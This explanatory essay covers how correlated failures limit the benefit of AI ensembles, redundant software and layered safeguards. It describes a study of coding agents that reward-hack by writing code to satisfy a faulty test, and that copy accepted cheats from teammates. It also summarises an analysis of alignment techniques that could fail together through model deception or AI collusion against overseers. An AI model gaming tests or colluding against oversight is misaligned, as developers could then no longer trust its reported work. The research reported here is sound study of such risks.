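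The audit also tested which of five measures predict the *gain*, which is the vote's accuracy minus the best member's. Four are averages over pairs of members, and the fifth, *focal diversity*, describes the whole trio. It is 1 if members only fail alone and 0 if they only fail together. The first column of figures gives each measure's plain rank correlation with the gain, and the others give the correlation with the best and average accuracy held fixed.

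| Measure | MMLU-Pro, plain | MMLU-Pro, accuracy fixed | TruthfulQA, accuracy fixed | MuSiQue, accuracy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the pair is wrong | −0.675 | 0.324 | 0.239 | 0.006 |
| Exactly one is wrong (disagreement) | −0.690 | 0.290 | 0.246 | −0.130 |
| Both are wrong (double fault) | −0.482 | −0.398 | −0.515 | −0.175 |
| Double fault as a share of cases where at least one is wrong | 0.517 | −0.209 | −0.179 | 0.163 |
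| Focal diversity | −0.486 | 0.106 | 0.085 | −0.335 |

Weak members make more errors and so disagree more, which is why the plain correlations misleadingly suggest that disagreement hurts and overlapping errors help. The first measure in the table is almost a measure of weakness, since its correlation with the average error rate on MMLU-Pro is 0.991. When accuracy is held fixed, four of the five correlations on MMLU-Pro change sign. Only the first measure and double fault have the expected sign on all three tests. On MuSiQue, the first measure's correlation is practically zero, and the double-fault result is also uncertain because its interval includes zero.

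Part of the double-fault result is arithmetic. By the identity for three members, the vote's accuracy falls by three points for each point that the average double fault rises, if the all-wrong rate stays the same. Another part comes from accuracy, because the other two members' accuracies can still vary when the best and average accuracy are fixed. For example, independent members with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% have an average double fault of 4.7%, and their vote is right 87.6% of the time. Independent members with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% have the same best and average accuracy, but their average double fault is 5.0% and their vote is right 86.8% of the time.

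With all three accuracies held fixed, the audit's correlations for double fault shrank to −0.284, −0.204 and −0.065. In an exploratory test on new questions, none of the five measures added much to a prediction based on the three accuracies alone. So a low double fault is a good sign in a trio, but accuracy is the better first check for anyone who has graded answers.

### Adding the model with the most new information

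*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) combines accuracy and diversity in one criterion. Its method adds models one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most *mutual information* about the right answer. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model that repeats an earlier one adds none, and neither does one that guesses at random.

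The study tested 12 models on medical exam questions converted to a yes-or-no form. It used 80% of the data to choose the models and to learn which verdict was usually right for each pattern of answers, then measured errors on the other 20%. An ensemble of five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for an ensemble of the five most accurate models, a difference of about 12 statements in each test set of 1,673. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, an ensemble of six chosen models had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

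The best single model on the medical questions, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the runs. The five most accurate models together were therefore no better than GPT-5-chat alone, and the five selected using the information criterion were only about half a percentage point better. The four most accurate models all came from OpenAI. The five selected using the criterion were two OpenAI models, then one each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google.

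A rule that penalised all similarity between answers did worse. After choosing GPT-5-chat, it added models with accuracies of 66% and 67%, and the ensemble's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Accurate models give similar answers mainly because they are right, so penalising similarity makes the rule less likely to choose them.

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that if models err independently and each is better than chance, the most accurate ones form the best ensemble. For equally accurate and equally correlated models under the Gaussian model, they prove that no rule for combining the answers, including majority voting, can get below the error floor.

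### When one right answer is enough

In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2026) tested coverage instead of voting. Ten open models from five families each wrote ten candidate solutions to every problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one candidate passed its tests, which does not guarantee that the code is correct. On 525 bugs from real Java projects, the best model solved 112, while the ten models together solved 205, 83% more. The gains were smaller on 164 simpler bugs (from 122 to 141) and 454 programming-contest problems (from 155 to 185).

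The 83% figure comes from comparing a hundred candidates with ten, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the variety of models. It is fairer to compare the methods when each has ten candidates to test. The table shows the results for the 525 bugs when a measure of code similarity is used to choose the candidates.

| Candidates tested for each bug | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
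| Ten from the best single model | 112 |
| The first from each of the ten models | 97 |
| The ten most similar to the rest of the pool | 25 |
| The ten least similar to the rest | 129 |
| Ten chosen to differ from one another | 164 |
| All hundred | 205 |

Choosing candidates that differ from one another fixed 46% more bugs than the best model did with the same number of tests, though it still required generating all hundred candidates. But on the contest problems it solved 160, fewer than the 169 solved by simply taking one candidate from each model.

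Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues call the failure of the most similar candidates a "popularity trap", because models often make the same mistake. These candidates also fail because ten near-copies have little more chance of including a correct solution than one attempt does, even when the popular solution is as likely to be right as any other. The result is strong evidence against testing ten similar programs, but it doesn't show that the most popular answer is a bad choice when only one is allowed.

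### Averaging forecasts

If the members give probabilities, an ensemble can average them instead of voting. Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 states that

(average forecast − y)² = average of (forecast − y)² − average of (forecast − average forecast)².

Suppose two members give probabilities of 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their average squared error is 0.085, and the last term, which measures their disagreement, is 0.0225. The average forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625, which equals 0.085 minus 0.0225.

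For a given average error among the members, more disagreement always makes the average forecast more accurate. This version of the argument from diversity needs no extra assumption, because squaring an average produces only products of two members' errors, so overlaps among three or more members don't affect the result. Like the other results, it guarantees an improvement over the average member but not over the best.

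Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, applied this idea to 113 questions about events in 2025. They divided each team's five places among five models and scored the team's average forecasts on a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. The best team gave two places to a model trained specially for forecasting and one each to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third best alone, but the best team without it scored 1.7 points less. Leaving out either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so alike that one could replace the other.

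These figures are weak evidence for that exact team because Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals. They also allowed each model at most three places, so no team could consist of a single model. A separate search over mixtures of three models did include single models, and it also favoured a mixture. Each place in a team gave a share of the weight to a model's average over three forecasts, so the comparison is between ways of weighting models and doesn't measure what one more forecast adds.

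*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models and concludes that three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The formula for the effective number of voters gives 1.2. But forecasting errors also correlate because some events are hard to predict. If every model gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin, their errors are perfectly correlated, even though no other forecast would be better. A high correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that the models arrive at their forecasts in similar ways.

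### Where the results agree and clash

The studies measure different outcomes against different standards, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

| | Outcome | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tieman and Markou | Majority vote of five | Ensembles of similar accuracy | 1.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 |
| *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* | Majority vote of three | Best member | Better in 0.6% to 10% of trios |
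| Turkmen and colleagues | Learned rule for five models | The five most accurate | 0.7 fewer wrong answers per 100 |
| Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues | Coverage with ten selected candidates | Ten from the best model | 52 more bugs solved out of 525 |
| Aitchison and colleagues | Average forecast | Best team without Grok 4 | 1.7 points higher |

The first two rows are compatible because diversity can make one ensemble's vote more accurate than another's even when both make more errors than the best single member. The much larger gain in the fourth row is for coverage, which requires only one member to be right.

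Studies disagree about which visible differences matter. Tieman and Markou found that difference in meaning predicted almost nothing, and Gorbett and colleagues found that difference in family barely changed the double fault. Yet the ensembles that Turkmen and colleagues chose gained by mixing families. Their method used graded answers, so it could pick the particular models from other families that were both accurate and informative, which a rule that only required different families could not do.

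### Members that see one another's work

In all of these studies, the members answered separately. Members that can read one another's work may fail together even if they rarely fail alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with AI agents that write code. Each problem included one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

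When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Copying makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose one agent works first and four others then see the result. If each of the five cheated independently 7% of the time, all five would cheat in fewer than two cases in a million. If instead the first cheats 7% of the time and each of the others copies an accepted cheat 94% of the time, all five cheat in 0.07 × 0.94⁴, or 5.5%, of cases. Testing each agent alone would reveal the 7% rate but not the copying.

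Overlap came from a shared instruction as well as from contact. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone with that sentence, 30 cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

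Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

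Whether agents copied a cheat also depended on the model. All 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, and all of them reported the faulty test instead of copying it. If one of these agents behaved the same way in a mixed team, it would prevent unanimous cheating, but the members who copied could still outvote it.

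## When may failure probabilities be added, and when multiplied?

If five agents each cheat 7% of the time and are independent, multiplying their probabilities shows that all five cheat in fewer than two cases in a million. In the example, copying made the true rate more than 30,000 times higher. By the union bound, which adds the probabilities instead, at least one of the five cheats in at most 35% of cases, whether or not they copy one another.

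The right calculation depends on how the system fails. A *chain* fails if any of its parts fails. If one person translates a document, another edits it and a third prints it, a mistake by any of them spoils the result. *Redundant checks* fail only if all of them fail. If three people look for the same fault, it is missed only when all three miss it.

| | Chain | Redundant checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when | any part fails | every check fails |
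| Highest failure probability, whatever the dependence | sum of the parts' failure probabilities, or 1 if smaller | smallest failure probability of any check |
| Failure probability under mutual independence | 1 − (product of the parts' success probabilities) | product of the checks' failure probabilities |

Redundant checks can't all fail unless the most reliable one does, so theechance that they all fail is at most that check's failure probability. They also can't all fail more often than any two of them fail together, so the smallest probability of a joint failure by two checks, if measured, is also an upper limit.

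Independence matters far more for redundant checks than for chains. A chain of five parts that each fail 1% of the time fails at most 5% of the time, and 4.9% of the time if the failures are independent. Five redundant checks with the same failure rate all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but possibly as often as once in a hundred if they are not.

For two components, positive correlation lowers a chain's failure probability by exactly as much as it raises a redundant pair's. Suppose each component fails 10% of the time and both fail together 5% of the time. A chain of the two fails 15% of the time instead of the 19% that independence implies, while a redundant pair fails 5% of the time instead of 1%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) extends the calculation to longer chains, which requires the correlation between each part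 and all the later parts together, not just the correlations between pairs. For example, Group C's three members are pairwise independent and each right half the time. A chain of them would never work, although multiplying their success rates gives a 12.5% chance that it would.

Real chains can be more reliable than either calculation suggests. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a caregiver robot that is safe if three layers of its control system all work. The layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. Adding the failure rates shows that all three work at least 77.0% of the time, and multiplying the success rates gives 78.7%. But the later layers work more often when the earlier ones have worked, so the true figure is 85.7%.

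### Arguments as chains

An argument with several premises is also a chain. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false. A statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. The union bound then implies that the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The philosopher Ernest Adams made this result central to his work on reasoning from uncertain premises.

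Ten premises that are each 95% probable therefore guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 50% probable. If the premises are independent, this lower bound rises to about 60%, and if they are all true or all false together, it is 95%. The conclusion may be more probable than these figures, since it could be true for some other reason.

The *preface paradox* comes from the same arithmetic. An author believes every statement in a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent statements, each 99% probable, the chance that all are true is about 5%. If believing something means finding it very probable, the author can reasonably believe each statement and also believe that at least one of them is false.

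*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proves a limit on how often a group of language models acts on a wrong answer, provided that two assumptions hold. To account for cases where they don't, the proof adds to this limit the probability that each assumption fails. The sum is still valid if the two assumptions tend to fail together.

### Ten safeguards

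Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss *defence in depth*, the strategy of using several safeguards so that if some fail, others still give protection. They compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail at once in one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single safeguard.

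Testing the safeguards in pairs would not settle which figure is closer.

| What is known about the ten safeguards | How often all ten can fail together |
|---|---|
| Each fails 10% of the time | up to 10% |
| Every pair is also independent | up to 1% |
| All ten are mutually independent | 0.00000001% |

The 1% in the middle row occurs if all ten fail together on 1% of cases and each fails alone on another 9%.

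A rare common cause, like the pages that the scanner skipped, has almost the same effect. If each of the ten safeguards fails 10% of the time overall, and a common cause makes them all fail at once 1% of the time but they otherwise fail independently, the correlation between any two is only 0.09. All ten then fail together a hundred million times as often as they would under mutual independence.

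### Which alignment techniques share their weaknesses?

Dung and Mai therefore ask which techniques for making AI systems safe could fail under the same conditions. They consider seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling to accept the technique's expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
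- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Judging:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learned in safety training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
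|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the kind they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI gives the ratings, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
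| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation; possibly cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; possibly capability and collusion |
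| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | Cost, generalisation; possibly deception and collusion |

("Possibly" marks conditions that Dung and Mai leave open, or on which their text and their summary table disagree.)

The three techniques at the top are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses. Using all three may therefore give little more protection than using one. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They also think researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

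This is a reasonable way to look for common causes, but it can't produce a joint failure rate. A condition appears in the table if the technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing under it, and Dung and Mai estimate neither that chance nor how likely the condition is. Two techniques that share five very unlikely weaknesses may be safer together than two that share one likely weakness. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and their lists incomplete. They leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which are often the extra layers in a real system, and note that some of the seven techniques may not work together.

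### Programs that different people write

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A second copy of a program gives no protection against a mistake in its code, because both copies contain the mistake. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write different programs for the same task, and the system compares or combines their outputs. Because the method is expensive, it was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models make programs cheap to write.

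The hope was that teams who never spoke to each other would produce programs that failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that this doesn't follow. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, and let θ be the share of them that fail on a particular input. θ measures how difficult that input is. If two teams work independently, their programs both fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives

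probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The average of θ is one program's failure rate, so multiplying gives (average θ)². The variance is positive unless practically all inputs are equally difficult. So whenever difficulty varies, the probability that two independently written programs fail together is higher than the product of their failure rates.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through an example with five possible inputs.

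| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| Difficulty θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

One program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but their joint failure rate is the average of θ², which is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. If one program fails, the input was probably number 3 or 4, and the other program then fails with probability 64%. Adding a third program reduces the joint failure rate only to 0.24%.

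These are averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written. A particular pair could do much better or much worse.

### Choosing different methods on purpose

The calculation changes if the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each method its own difficulty for every input, θA and θB. The probability that both programs fail is then

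(average θA) × (average θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose 1% of inputs involve difficult geometry and a different 1% involve difficult timing. Half of the programs written with method A fail on the geometry inputs, half of those written with method B fail on the timing inputs, and no program fails on anything else. Programs written with either method then fail on 0.5% of inputs on average. Two programs written with the same method fail together on 0.25% of inputs on average, but a program written with A and one written with B never fail on the same input.

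Mixing methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, 2θAθB is at most θA² + θB². Averaging over inputs shows that a mixed pair's joint failure rate is never higher than the average of the rates for two A programs and two B programs. If those two rates are equal, mixing can't raise the joint failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a mixed pair can fail more often than two A programs if method B is much worse, and that mixing equally reliable methods can make a majority vote of three less reliable.

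They also see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Engineers would need to know which inputs are difficult for each method, and they rarely have enough programs to find out.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that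 had already been tested extensively.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect only about 127 such cases given their individual failure rates. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

| Programs that failed on the same case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
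|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

One pair of programs reached the upper limit for redundant checks. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them, so adding program 20 gave no protection against program 8's failures. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

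Some of the shared failures came from subtle mistakes that several students made. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle.

Redundancy still helped. The counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together on 13 cases in a million, while an average single program failed on 702. The joint failure rate was 36 times what independence predicts, but only 1/54 of the single-program rate. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes of three programs were also about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, though some trios were less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and Miller later estimated the covariance between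 two methods from this experiment's data and found it positive. It was negative in another experiment that used deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics described the programming as casual classroom work on a small problem, with too little testing and no strict rules for keeping the teams apart. They expected a rigorous process to remove most of the shared faults. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

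Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had found many such faults in their own experiment. They found no test of independence in the published UCLA results. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs that had also rejected independence, and one of the critics was among its researchers. As for quality, their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average. Programs in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27%, although the test cases in that experiment may have been unusually difficult.

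Knight and Leveson have much the better case on the question the experiment was designed to answer. The critics could still be right that stricter methods reduce shared failures, but they would need counts of joint failures to show it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, not that N-version programming was useless.

For the most demanding uses, experiments can't settle whether failure probabilities may be multiplied. American aviation rules require that critical systems fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Two programs that each fail once in 32,000 hours would together meet this standard if their failures were independent. By the rule of three, confirming each program's rate would take about 96,000 hours (11 years) of testing without a failure. Confirming the pair's rate directly would take about three billion hours (340,000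 years) without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels and that the arguments for taking it as an axiom are too weak.

### Chains and redundant paths of AI agents

People who build systems from several AI agents often multiply the agents' reliabilities. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code, not a language model, checked whether each had followed its rules. The first agent always ran the same small Mistral model, and the second ran either that model or one of two others.

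| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Smaller model from the same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Model from another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

With two copies of the same model, multiplying underestimates how often both agents succeed and how often both fail. It gives a 38.1% chance that both succeed on a task, but both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, so a chain is much more reliable than calculated. Both failed two and a half times as often as calculated, so a redundant pair would be much less reliable than calculated. Some shared failures may have happened because the second agent received bad work from the first, but that can't be the whole explanation, since agents that worked side by side without seeing each other's output also tended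 to fail together.

Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend using different models for redundancy, and found no consistent further benefit from using models from different companies. In all six comparisons, agents' failures were less strongly associated when the models differed, on a measure that doesn't depend on how often each agent fails. But the effect on joint failure was modest. Using another company's model lowered it by about three percentage points, and using the smaller model raised it by two, because that model failed more often.

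Hailperin's linear program can give a lower limit on the probability that every agent in a chain succeeds, without assuming that the agents are independent. The method starts by measuring how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair or trio succeeds together. Each measured rate gets a Clopper–Pearson interval, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of intervals. The program then finds the lowest probability that all the agents succeed, given those intervals. This limit is valid at the chosen confidence level however the agents depend on each other, provided the tasks are independent of one another.

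In a test of the method with four agents and 717 tasks, all four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Using data on single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed a joint success rate of only 24.6%. Adding data on trios raised this to 41.2%. Directly counting the tasks on which all four succeeded gives a lower limit of about 50%, so this is again the better approach if someone has run the whole system together. The guarantee no longer holds if a model is replaced or the mix of tasks changes.

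Fitting a standard model of dependence instead can be worse than having little data. In a simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues used three components that all succeeded together 33.0% of the time. A Gaussian model with the same single and pairwise success rates gives 39.2%. A 95% lower limit from the fitted model should be at or below the true rate in at least 95% of trials. It met that standard in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The limit from the linear program was valid in every trial.

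These calculations assume that whatever combines the agents' outputs never fails. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and Aslansefat, 2026) drops that assumption for a system that extracts chemical-hazard statements. A majority vote among three models protected against the weakest model but was not clearly better than the best one. If the program that counts the votes failed 5% of the time, most of the vote's advantage over the middle model would disappear.

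A system that combines several checks fails if all the checks fail or if the combining step fails, so the failure rate of the combining step has to be added to the rate at which all the checks fail together. Suppose ten independent safeguards all fail together once in ten billion cases, but they all rely on one alarm that fails once in a thousand. The system then fails about once in a thousand cases, and an eleventh safeguard would make almost no difference.
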